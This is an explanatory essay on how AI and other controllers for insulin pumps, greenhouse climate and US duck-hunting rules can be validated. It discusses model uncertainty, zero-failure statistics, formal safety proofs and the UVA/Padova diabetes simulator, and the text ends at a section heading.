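# Validating AI controllers for ecosystems, crops and bodies that cannot be fully simulated

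## AI controllers, open biological systems and what validation means

A controller is a system that repeatedly measures something and chooses actions to steer it. Some controllers regulate living systems, for example by managing a patient's blood sugar, the climate around a crop or the number of ducks on a continent. Engineers and wildlife agencies have run such controllers for decades with fairly simple rules, and researchers now also train them with machine learning. They are harder to test than a lift or a thermostat because nobody has a complete model of a patient, a tomato crop or a duck population, and a trial on the real thing may be slow, dangerous or impossible to repeat. Validation is about deciding what evidence is good enough, despite these limits, to let a controller take over.

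### Three loops

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it from outside. An automated insulin delivery system does part of this for them, using a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin, and software that connects the two. *Metabolic and Hormonal Responses to Isomaltulose Ingestion* describes one commercial system, the MiniMed 780G, which adjusts its background dose every five minutes. The user picks a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 milligrams per decilitre and can raise it to 150 for exercise. The user still has to announce meals to the system, because injected insulin acts slowly. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it starts to act after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks at one to two hours, by which time much of a meal's effect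 on blood glucose has already occurred.

A controller's policy is the rule that turns its measurements into actions. In an insulin pump, the policy can be a short formula that responds to the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the speed of change. It can also be a neural network, or a calculation that forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and picks the dose with the best forecast. In every case the pump runs in a closed loop, which means that each action changes the next measurement, which shapes the next action. This makes a controller harder to evaluate than, say, software that reads X-rays. If the pump gives slightly too much insulin at noon, it must respond at one o'clock to a lower glucose reading that it helped cause. An evaluator cannot check each dose against a fixed list of correct doses, because a different earlier dose would have led to different later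 readings.

A greenhouse is a slower control loop. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) provides a simulated tomato greenhouse and a conventional rule-based policy to compare with learned ones. The policy turns on the heating when the air falls below 19.5°C in the light period or 16.5°C in the dark, and opens the roof vents when the air is 5°C too warm or the relative humidity passes 85%. In the light period it also injects carbon dioxide whenever the concentration drops below 800 parts per million. The air responds quickly to these actions, but the grower cares about the harvest, so *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control* (2024) scores control of a lettuce greenhouse over a whole growth cycle, as the sale value of the crop minus the cost of energy and carbon dioxide.

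The regulation of duck hunting in the United States is slower still. Each year officials choose among a few packages of season lengths and daily bag limits, which range from closed through restrictive and moderate to liberal. The chosen package works like a yearly quota, although nobody fixes the number of birds. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the choice is based on a computed table that gives the best package for the long-term harvest under each combination of duck numbers and habitat conditions. The 2024 surveys found 6.61 million mallards in the middle of the continent and 5.16 million ponds, and for that combination the table prescribed a liberal season in 2025. This arrangement is a controller, even though people take the measurements and sign the rules.

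The three loops give an evaluator very different amounts of evidence. The table below sets out rough orders of magnitude.

| Loop | Time between actions | Time until the outcome shows | Independent repetitions in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | 5–10 minutes | Hours for one dose; years for complications of diabetes | Some hundreds of days per person, which resemble one another; many people at once |
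| Greenhouse climate | Minutes | Minutes to hours for the air; weeks to months for the harvest | One to several crops per greenhouse |
| Duck-hunting rules | One year | About two years from the count that set the rule | One |

The two-year delay for ducks comes from the timing of surveys and hunting seasons. Officials used counts from 2024 to set the rules for the season that opened in autumn 2025 and closed by 31 January 2026, so the 2026 breeding survey was the first that could show their effect. Officials have made a little over 30 such decisions since the programme began in 1995, while a pump that adjusts every five minutes makes as many in under three hours.

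Independent observations matter as much as fast ones, and it is easy to overcount them. The pump makes about a hundred thousand adjustments a year, but they all concern one body with one set of habits, so they provide little evidence about the next patient, and adding patients helps much more. Adding greenhouse compartments on one site helps less than it seems to, because they share the same weather. Officials set separate duck-hunting rules for four migration corridors, called flyways, but these are not four independent experiments, because birds from different breeding areas mix during the hunting season.

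### What makes a living system open

In an open system, weather, organisms, people or materials cross the boundary, and not all of them are measured. All three control loops act on open systems, though a greenhouse is less open than a marsh.

Food enters the body several times a day, and an insulin pump's only information about it is the user's estimate of the carbohydrate content. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues point out that this estimate leaves out fat and protein, which can delay and prolong the rise in glucose. Exercise, stress, illness and hormones also change how much insulin a person needs. *Beyond Expected Patterns in Insulin Needs of People With Type 1 Diabetes* describes their effects as lagging, long-lasting and underexplored. The sensor measures only the combined effect of food and these other factors on glucose, after a delay.

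A greenhouse only partly isolates a crop from its surroundings. Sunlight, outside temperature and wind still drive the climate indoors, and opening the vents exchanges air with the outside. Insects, fungal spores and workers come in through the door. A duck population is not enclosed at all. The mallards that American hunters shoot may have hatched in another country, on ponds whose number depends on the year's rain and snow.

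Much of what drives these systems goes unmeasured. Some quantities would cost too much to record everywhere, and pumps have no suitable sensor for others, such as stress. Measuring can also destroy the thing measured. A grower, for example, can find a lettuce's dry weight directly only by cutting and drying it. Researchers do not record factors they have not yet recognised as causes. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that natural systems are never closed, so no numerical model of one can be shown to be true.

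### Four kinds of uncertainty

The waterfowl reports of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service list four sources of uncertainty that managers face: environmental variation, partial controllability, partial observability and structural uncertainty. The list was drawn up for ducks, but it fits bodies and crops equally well. An equation from van Laatum and colleagues helps to show where each one enters. They write their greenhouse as

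x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), d(k), p )

Here x(k) is the state of the greenhouse and its crop at step k, u(k) is what the equipment does, d(k) is the weather, and p is fixed numbers such as the heat loss through the glass. The function f describes how these combine to produce the next state. The controller receives observations y rather than x itself, and its policy turns y into an action.

Environmental variation is the uncertainty about the future that enters through d. For a greenhouse it is mostly weather, which the controller knows only as an uncertain forecast. For a person with diabetes it is an unplanned run for the bus or a fever. The Service's example is the number of ponds in the Prairie Pothole Region, where water conditions influence how well ducks reproduce. A longer record helps with this uncertainty by showing how much the weather or the number of ponds usually varies, as long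 as the future resembles the record.

A controller may also choose one action and get another. This gap between the chosen action and u is called partial controllability. *Fully closed-loop systems* points out that the system cannot deliver insulin effectively when a pump comes loose or an infusion site fails. A grower who opens the vents to dry the air also lets out heat and carbon dioxide, because each piece of equipment acts on the same shared climate. The gap is wider with ducks, because officials set the season but hunters do the shooting. The harvest under a given set of rules depends on the weather, the timing of migration and how many people hunt. For 2025 the Service predicted that a liberal season would take about 11% of adult male mallards in the mid-continent population, but officials could not enforce that figure.

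Partial observability is the gap between x and y. A glucose sensor measures the fluid between cells, and its readings lag behind blood glucose when glucose is changing quickly, after meals and during exercise. In the lettuce simulation of *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), the controller receives the crop's dry weight at every step, which a real greenhouse would have to estimate from other measurements. The mallard count of 6.61 million has a standard error of 0.25 million, so the true figure could plausibly be half a million higher or lower. The COVID-19 pandemic left the Service without a usable count in 2020 and 2021, so it used model estimates instead.

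Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about f itself, or which account of the underlying biology is right. Biologists have long argued over whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them. If they add, every duck shot in November means one fewer in spring. If the survivors instead live longer because there are fewer of them, a population can bear heavier hunting with little decline. The same duck count can therefore lead to different hunting seasons, depending on which account managers use. *Adaptive Management and the Regulation of Waterfowl Harvests* ranks North American waterfowl among the most thoroughly investigated living things in the world, yet still calls the impact of hunting regulations highly uncertain. In type 1 diabetes, exercise can lower glucose, leave it steady or raise it, depending on factors including its intensity, its timing and the insulin already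 in the body (*Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*). A model in which exercise only lowers glucose will get the direction of change wrong for some workouts. For crops, *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) notes that conclusions about energy-aware control depend on how the modeller represents heat exchange, humidity and crop growth.

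Structural uncertainty is the hardest of the four to test, so studies usually vary the parameters p instead and leave the equations f unchanged. The 2026 lettuce study redraws all 28 of its model's parameters at every step, within 2.5% of their normal values. Van Laatum and colleagues vary 28 crop parameters by up to 30%. *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control* goes further and uses parameter uncertainty to represent both modelling errors and bad weather forecasts. The paper acknowledges that this makes even the ideal gas constant uncertain in its model, although its value is known. Such tests can show whether a controller copes with a somewhat different crop, but not what happens if the equations lack an important process, because changing the existing parameters cannot add it.

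### Policies learned from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The training program tries actions, receives a number after each one that scores the result, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It aims at the largest expected total over time:

r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

Here r(k) is the reward at step k, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method suits problems such as insulin dosing, where each action affects what happens later. In GreenLight-Gym, the reward is the value of new fruit growth minus the cost of heating, lighting and carbon dioxide, with a penalty whenever the air goes outside set limits, such as 15 to 34°C for temperature.

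Learning by trial takes a very large number of trials, many of them bad, so developers usually train the policy in a simulator, a computer model of the real system, where mistakes don't kill real crops. But the policy can only learn what the simulator contains. Van Laatum and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out the harm extreme humidity does to yield and quality. A policy trained purely for profit in such a model could earn high rewards in air that would damage a real crop. They use penalties to guard against this, which works for the dangers the designer has thought of.

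The same testing problem applies to controllers that don't use reinforcement learning. The commercial insulin systems mostly use older kinds of policy, and the duck table comes from an optimisation over explicit population models. Like learned policies, they depend on somebody's account of the biology and can fail where that account is wrong. The problem is more pressing for a learned policy, because training searches for whatever scores well and will find the simulator's mistakes if they raise the score.

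### Validation and verification

Verification checks that software meets its specification, while validation checks that the specified system suits its purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Suppose an insulin pump's specification tells it to halve insulin delivery whenever the user reports exercise. Engineers can verify that the code does so every time, but they need validation to find out whether halving is safe for somebody whose glucose rises during a sprint, because code review can't show that.

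In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) defines validation as showing that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. The modeller must specify the purpose, criteria and context beforehand, and Rykiel considers failure to state the criteria the most common problem with ecological models. If the context changes, the model needs validating again, although it remains valid for the old one. By this standard, a pump validated in adults needs separate validation for small children. Rykiel also warns that a model can predict well without having the right mechanism. Such a model is good enough for forecasting under familiar conditions, but it is a weaker basis for a controller, whose actions may push the system into unfamiliar ones.

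Medical regulators ask the narrower question of whether a computational model accurately represents the real world. Pathmanathan (2024) describes validation this way in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation of the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on simulations in device submissions. Under the guidance, the evidence required depends on the model's "context of use", meaning its role in answering a particular question, and on the harm that a wrong answer could do. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean curating data or tuning a model during development, and RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance* reports that the agency tried to clarify the difference in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. A developer who reports good "validation" results may mean only that the model did well on data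 held back during training.

Validation for a controller of a living system is most usefully defined broadly, as gathering grounds for trusting a model or controller for a stated use. A simulator may predict glucose well enough to rank two pumps but still be too crude to reveal a rare, dangerous low. A controller may work well in patients even though the simulator behind it was poor, because frequent measurement lets it correct many of its own errors. Evidence about the simulator is therefore not enough to validate the controller. Both need a specific stated use so that the claim can be tested, such as "safe for adults at home who announce their meals" rather than just "safe".

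## What theory says a test can and cannot establish

Passing a test can prove less than it appears to, even when the test addresses a specific, stated claim. Some of the reasons are logical or mathematical, so they apply even to a carefully run test.

### Several models can fit the same data

Oreskes and colleagues wrote mainly about models of groundwater and rock, including those meant to show that a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain would be safe. They started by arguing that a correct model's predictions will match the data, but a match doesn't show that the model is correct, because a different model might predict the same thing. They expected the same to be true of many biological models.

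The dispute over whether hunting deaths add to ducks' natural deaths or replace them shows how this can happen. Suppose hunters take 11% of a population every year, and surveys find that about 62% of the birds survive from one year to the next. If hunting deaths add to natural deaths, 70% would survive without hunting, and hunting cuts this to 0.70 × 0.89, or 62%. If they only replace natural deaths, 62% would survive either way. Both models fit every year of the record, but they predict different results if officials close the season: 70% survival under the first and 62% under the second. Another twenty years of hunting at the same rate wouldn't show which model is right, but changing the rate might.

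Errors inside one model can also cancel out. A glucose simulator might understate both how far a meal raises glucose and how far insulin lowers it. It could still track ordinary mealtimes well, because people usually take insulin when they eat. The errors would show only when a controller gave insulin without a meal and the patient's glucose fell further than predicted. Oreskes and colleagues point out that there is often no way to know whether errors have cancelled.

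Modellers commonly guard against such mistakes by tuning the model on one part of their data and checking it against the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually does poorly on the check and the modeller tunes it again, so the reserved data no longer provide an independent test. They also cite a review of five studies that compared forecasts from supposedly validated hydrological models with what happened. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately, and in several cases the modellers had tuned them on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. A greenhouse model tuned on one mild spring has the same weakness, although we can't estimate how often glucose simulators fail from five hydrological models.

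Rykiel, who defines validation as fitness for a stated use, accepts the logic but disputes the conclusion. He borrows the ecologist Hal Caswell's distinction between a model's role as a theory and its role as a predictive tool. A model that fails as a theory can still pass as a tool. Users can then gradually widen the tool's range by testing it under new conditions, and restrict it to the old ones when it fails.

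Oreskes and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. In their notes, they ask who decides what is adequate and warn that a modeller who can't meet a criterion may replace it with an easier one. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer set the criterion in advance, as credibility rules for medical models try to ensure, but not to give up on validation. Rykiel's position is more useful for controllers. By his standard, both duck models are fit for forecasting survival under the current rules, but not yet for choosing new rules.

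### A good fit can mislead a controller

A textbook example shows that the problem can arise even when two models differ only slightly. It comes from Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, and JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control software, works through it numerically. The first system is

100/(s+1)

This is shorthand for a differential equation linking an input u to an output y. Multiplying by s means taking the rate of change, so the expression stands for

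dy/dt + y = 100u

Without input, y decays towards zero. If somebody switches the input from 0 to 1 and holds it there, y climbs towards 100 along the curve 100(1 − e^(−t)), reaching 63 after one unit of time and 95 after three. Engineers call this curve the step response. The second system is

100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²)

The second system is the first with two short lags added, each lasting 0.025 units of time. Its step response follows nearly the same curve about 0.05 units late, and the two responses never differ by more than about 4.5 on a scale of 100. JuliaControl adds random noise to readings from the first system and notes that it would be very hard to tell which model fits them better. A statistician who already had both formulas could tell them apart with enough readings, but a modeller who had never thought of the extra lags would probably see a good fit and not look for another model.

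Now suppose a controller sets the input equal to the target minus the output, an arrangement called unit feedback. With a target r, the first system becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r. It settles within a few hundredths of a unit of time, at 99% of the target. For the second system, stability depends on the solutions of (s+1)(0.025s+1)² + 100 = 0, which multiplies out to

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0

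Each solution s adds a movement that behaves like e^(st), so the system settles only if every solution has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this happens exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the two outer ones. Here the middle product is 0.050625 × 1.05 = 0.0532 and the outer product is 0.000625 × 101 = 0.0631, so the system does not settle. The output swings about seven times per unit of time, and the swings double in size roughly every half unit.

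The lags cause the trouble because this controller corrects errors so strongly. In the first system, it removes most of an error within about 0.01 units of time. In the second, a correction takes about 0.05 units to show its effect, so the controller keeps correcting after it has already done enough. Insulin injected under the skin creates a similar danger because a controller may respond to a high reading by giving another dose before the last one has acted.

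A gentler controller avoids the instability. If the controller multiplies the error by a constant before applying it, the second system is stable for any constant below about 0.84, and JuliaControl gets a well-behaved response with 0.2. The simple model is therefore good enough for designing a cautious controller but dangerous for an aggressive one, so a statement of the model's intended use has to include how strongly the controller will respond to error.

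Conversely, two systems can behave very differently without feedback and almost identically with it. Consider 100/(s−1), which stands for dy/dt − y = 100u. Left alone, this system runs away from zero. Two units of time after the input is switched on, its output has passed 600, while that of 100/(s+1) is at 86, so either would look like a terrible model of the other. Under unit feedback, however, their stability equations are s + 99 = 0 and s + 101 = 0, and both settle almost at once, within about 1% of the target. This similarity lasts only while the feedback works. If the sensor fails, 100/(s−1) runs away while 100/(s+1) drifts back to rest.

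Control engineers can measure the distance between two systems under feedback with the ν-gap, which runs from 0 for identical systems to 1. JuliaControl gives a distance of 0.89 between the first system and its lagged twin, but only 0.02 between the first system and the runaway one. A controller that stabilises a model with a certain margin is guaranteed to stabilise any system whose distance from the model is no greater than that margin. But nobody has the formula for a real living body, so nobody can simply compute its distance from the model.

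Adding detail to a model does not reliably make it better for testing a controller. In *Reticulating Splines*, lecture notes on robot simulators, Recht (2026) argues that a model must be accurate in exactly the right places, and that people usually can't know those places in advance. Recht mentions work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one. In wildlife management, better forecasts can even lead to worse decisions.

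Records from a controller that is already running have a further limitation, which a much simplified glucose model can show:

x(k+1) = a x(k) − b u(k)

Let x(k) be how far glucose is above target at step k, and let u(k) be the extra insulin given. Without extra insulin, a share a of the excess would remain after one step, and each unit of extra insulin lowers glucose by b. Suppose the controller always gives u(k) = g x(k), where g sets its strength. Then x(k+1) = (a − bg) x(k). If g is 0.5 and the records show 60% of the excess remaining after each step, the patient could have a = 1 and b = 0.8, or a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, because the records determine only a − 0.5b.

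The difference matters when a developer proposes a stronger controller with g = 2.5. In the less sensitive patient, with b = 0.4, the excess shrinks to a fifth at each step. In the more sensitive one, glucose swings above and below the target by the same amount indefinitely. Recht gives the general form of this result for systems with many variables. More records from the old controller would not distinguish the two patients. That would take an experiment in which someone varies the insulin in ways not determined by the glucose reading.

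### What a record without failures can show

Testing the controller on the real system avoids relying on a model, but the harms that matter most may be rare, and a trial may end without any. A simple calculation gives the most that such a record can establish. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

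(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. After 100 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 1% or 2%.

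The natural unit for harms that build up over time is the patient-year, meaning one patient followed for one year. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the Poisson distribution for such counts. If the rate of harm is λ per patient-year, the chance of seeing none in T patient-years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Ruling out a harm that occurs once per 100 patient-years therefore takes about 300 patient-years without an event, for example 300 people followed for a year. After only 100 patient-years, a controller with that rate of harm would have a 37% chance of showing no events. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 patient-years. Past records can't easily supply the missing patient-years, because few of them may match what a new controller would have done.

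*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that after a million safe miles, a self-driving car's failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. By the same arithmetic, that holds with about 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would require three million safe miles. The paper adds that its inference could fail if other drivers changed their behaviour around such cars.

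The rule also assumes that any failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harms before they interpret a count of zero. If monitoring catches only half of the dangerous lows in a trial, 300 patient-years with none recorded rule out rates above two per 100 patient-years, rather than above one. Some harms also occur without the treatment, so a trial should not expect zero cases. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that 1,250 patients without liver trouble would put the rate of liver trouble below 2.4 per 1,000. About 16 cases were expected in such a population even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group. The same problem applies to dangerous lows, which people with type 1 diabetes have with or without an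 automated pump.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail outdoors. Suppose a new irrigation controller runs on ten field plots for one season and no crop fails. If the plots were independent, the exact formula would put the risk of failure below 26% per plot (the approximation 3/n, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%). But the plots shared the same weather. If the controller works in ordinary seasons but ruins half of all plots in very wet ones, ten healthy plots almost certainly mean that this season wasn't very wet, and they provide almost no information about how often very wet seasons occur. For risks that depend on the season, the trial provides only one observation, and the formula with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95%.

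Adding a hundred plots on the same farm would hardly change that figure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one season in ten is ruinous, the farm would need 29 good seasons in a row. Trials in regions with unrelated weather could provide those seasons sooner, and a greenhouse operator could create some of the dangerous conditions on purpose. The ten plots are still useful for finding faults that affect plots individually, such as a stuck valve.

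A cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that 95% upper bounds may mislead when people use them in later calculations. Suppose an established insulin controller causes two serious harms per 100 patient-years, and a new one has completed 100 patient-years with none. The rule of three gives the new controller an upper bound of three per 100, so anyone who treated the bound as an estimate would reject the new controller, although the evidence slightly favours it. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the record with existing knowledge, stated openly as a prior probability. That works well when the new controller resembles older ones with long records, but for a learned policy unlike any earlier controller, the prior may be little more than the developer's optimism.

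### Proofs that hold inside a model

Because ruling out rare harms takes so much testing, some researchers want to prove safety instead. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of failure.

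In the simplified glucose model, suppose nobody knows a particular patient's a and b, but physiologists agree that a lies between 0.8 and 1 and b between 0.4 and 0.8. The specification is that any excess glucose must die away, which requires a − bg to stay between −1 and 1. For positive g, a − bg is always below 1. It is lowest when a and b are both 0.8, and it then stays above −1 only if g is less than 2.25. A controller with g = 2 therefore meets the specification for every patient in the range, including those nobody has tested, which no trial could show.

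But suppose insulin really takes one extra step to act. The equation becomes x(k+1) = a x(k) − bg x(k−1), and the excess dies away only if bg is less than 1. For a patient with b = 0.8, the same controller has bg = 1.6, so the swings grow until something else stops them. The proof contained no error, but the model left out the lag, as in the textbook example, and widening the ranges for a and b would not have added it.

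Critics of this approach focus on that weakness. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that biology has nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, people could not measure a system's starting state accurately enough for strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool objects that even with such a proof, somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They say engineers, who have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, may be unable to do so for systems that interact with "sensitive ecosystems", where machine learning would have to supply the model. They also acknowledge that many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

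Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. An insulin pump takes about 105,000 steps a year, so an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 90% chance of safety over that year. A 99% guarantee needs an ε of about one in ten million.

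Someone would have to show that ε is this small. By the rule of three, that would take about 30 million independent steps without a model error, or about 300 patient-years. A direct test of the controller needs the same number of patient-years to rule out one harm per 100 patient-years. The formula overstates the risk, because many model errors are harmless, and a well-tested model could support proofs about several controllers. But each new controller may push the body into states where nobody has checked the model, so the proof reduces the need for testing less than one might hope.

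Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This argument may hold for very capable AI, but it has little bearing on an insulin pump, which can give an overdose without understanding anything. A more general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This is true, and probably the best argument for the approach in biology. A physiologist who reads the glucose equation can object that insulin takes time to act, whereas a trial report may never reveal that anyone assumed it acts immediately.

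In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe proposal, replies that physicists have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Engineers can choose the software in a pump, but they can't choose the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that the laws of physics aren't enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems now do so, but getting better at proving theorems doesn't provide the missing facts about cells.

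The talk *Provably Safe AI* suggests banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law bans selling drugs without them. The comparison supports asking for such bounds, but drug developers get theirs largely by counting harms in patients, not from a complete model of the body.

A more modest use of proofs may suit living systems better. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. They note that just turning a controller off may be unsafe. For an insulin pump, the backup could be a fixed background dose chosen by a clinician. Engineers could then prove that the pump always switches to this dose when glucose readings differ from the forecast by more than a set amount. The proof would mostly concern software, but the safety of the backup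 dose would still depend on the patient.

The largest public test of these ideas has moved away from physical systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees as part of the programme (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). By November the programme was shifting towards information technology, partly because feedback loops there are much faster. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the programme needed results sooner.

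The agency later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, though the existing projects will run to completion. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, on proving software and hardware secure. This change doesn't show that proofs about bodies or ecosystems are impossible, since the agency gave other reasons for it.

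Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, still includes medical-device controllers among possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027. For scientific models, including those of ecosystems and biodiversity, the plan says that "the goal is not certified autonomy" and instead proposes making the models easier to audit and combine. It also suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness. A consistency check could reveal that two parts of a duck model assume different survival rates, but not which rate is right.

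## Simulators and digital twins of the body

A model of the body can be internally consistent and still be wrong, so it has to be checked against measurements from patients. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, which developers use to test insulin controllers before anyone wears them.

### Inside the simulator

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of the simulator, from 2008, which connects the controller under test to a virtual patient, a virtual glucose sensor and a virtual insulin pump. As in real life, the controller receives only the sensor's readings.

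The virtual patient consists of differential equations for compartments, which are stores whose contents mix evenly. Glucose has two compartments. G₁ is the amount in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and G₂ is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle:

dG₁/dt = liver output + absorbed meal − brain use − kidney loss − k₁G₁ + k₂G₂

dG₂/dt = k₁G₁ − k₂G₂ − uptake

Brain use, which includes the red blood cells, is constant, and the kidneys remove glucose only above a threshold. Insulin reduces the liver's output and increases uptake by the slower tissues:

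uptake = (V₀ + V₁X) G₂ / (K + G₂)

Here X is insulin's delayed effect, and V₀, V₁ and K are constants for each patient. The fraction makes uptake level off when glucose is plentiful. Insulin has two compartments, one for the liver and one for the blood. A meal passes through two compartments in the stomach, for solid and liquid food, and then one in the gut. How fast the stomach empties depends on how much it holds.

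The model has 26 adjustable parameters for each patient, and the source of their values is a weakness. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that the developers fitted the model to 204 healthy people, for whom they had estimates of glucose flows as well as concentrations. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that reliable figures for how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The team kept that variation and shifted the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. It then made simulated adolescents less sensitive to insulin than adults, and simulated children more sensitive.

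The team drew 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children from these distributions. The virtual adults need 21 to 98 units of insulin a day, so a controller has to work for very different bodies. But the virtual children are two steps removed from the measurements.

The virtual sensor adds calibration errors, the delay between blood and the fluid under the skin, and random noise in which each error resembles the one before. A controller can average out independent errors, but not a reading that stays too high. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients. The real sensors were within 10 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of the true value 68.5% of the time, and the simulated ones 66.7%. The comparison ignored the order of the errors, so it shows that they are about the right size but not that they persist for the right length of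 time.

The virtual pump delivers insulin in small steps, and the insulin then takes time to pass from under the skin into the blood. Kovatchev and colleagues used it to simulate a failure that nobody could test on a person, in which a faulty pump empties its whole 300-unit reservoir at full speed. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, and took more than two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. Designers can use these times to work out how quickly an alarm has to work.

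### What the regulator accepted in 2008

Developers used to test insulin controllers on animals before a first human trial. On 18 January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator as a substitute for the animal stage (Cobelli, 2022, *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). On 17 April the agency cleared a human trial in Virginia based on simulations alone. The University of Virginia credited this approach with cutting development time from several years to six months.

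*Diabetes Technology* (2012) says that simulating one patient for a day takes under two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 virtual patients takes less than ten minutes. Kovatchev and colleagues also argue that a large virtual population represents the differences between people better than a small animal study can. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018) reports that nobody had used animals to design these controllers since the FDA's decision.

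The FDA did not accept the simulator as a replacement for human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients, and that it was premature to speak of FDA approval. Later papers have described the simulator less carefully. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tests a partly learned controller on 20 virtual patients in an open-source copy of the simulator. The paper describes the original simulator as FDA-approved and as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability".

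The Jaeb Center, which held a full copy of the simulator, checked controllers for the consortium that ran the early trials. By Cobelli's count, the consortium submitted 140 versions from about 16 projects, or nearly nine per project. Revising a controller that many times against one set of virtual patients could tune it to the simulator's quirks. Oreskes and colleagues described the same problem with modellers who keep returning to the data they reserved for testing. Human trials provided a fresh test. The first multinational trial, *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010), found fewer night-time lows under closed-loop control.

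### Too few lows

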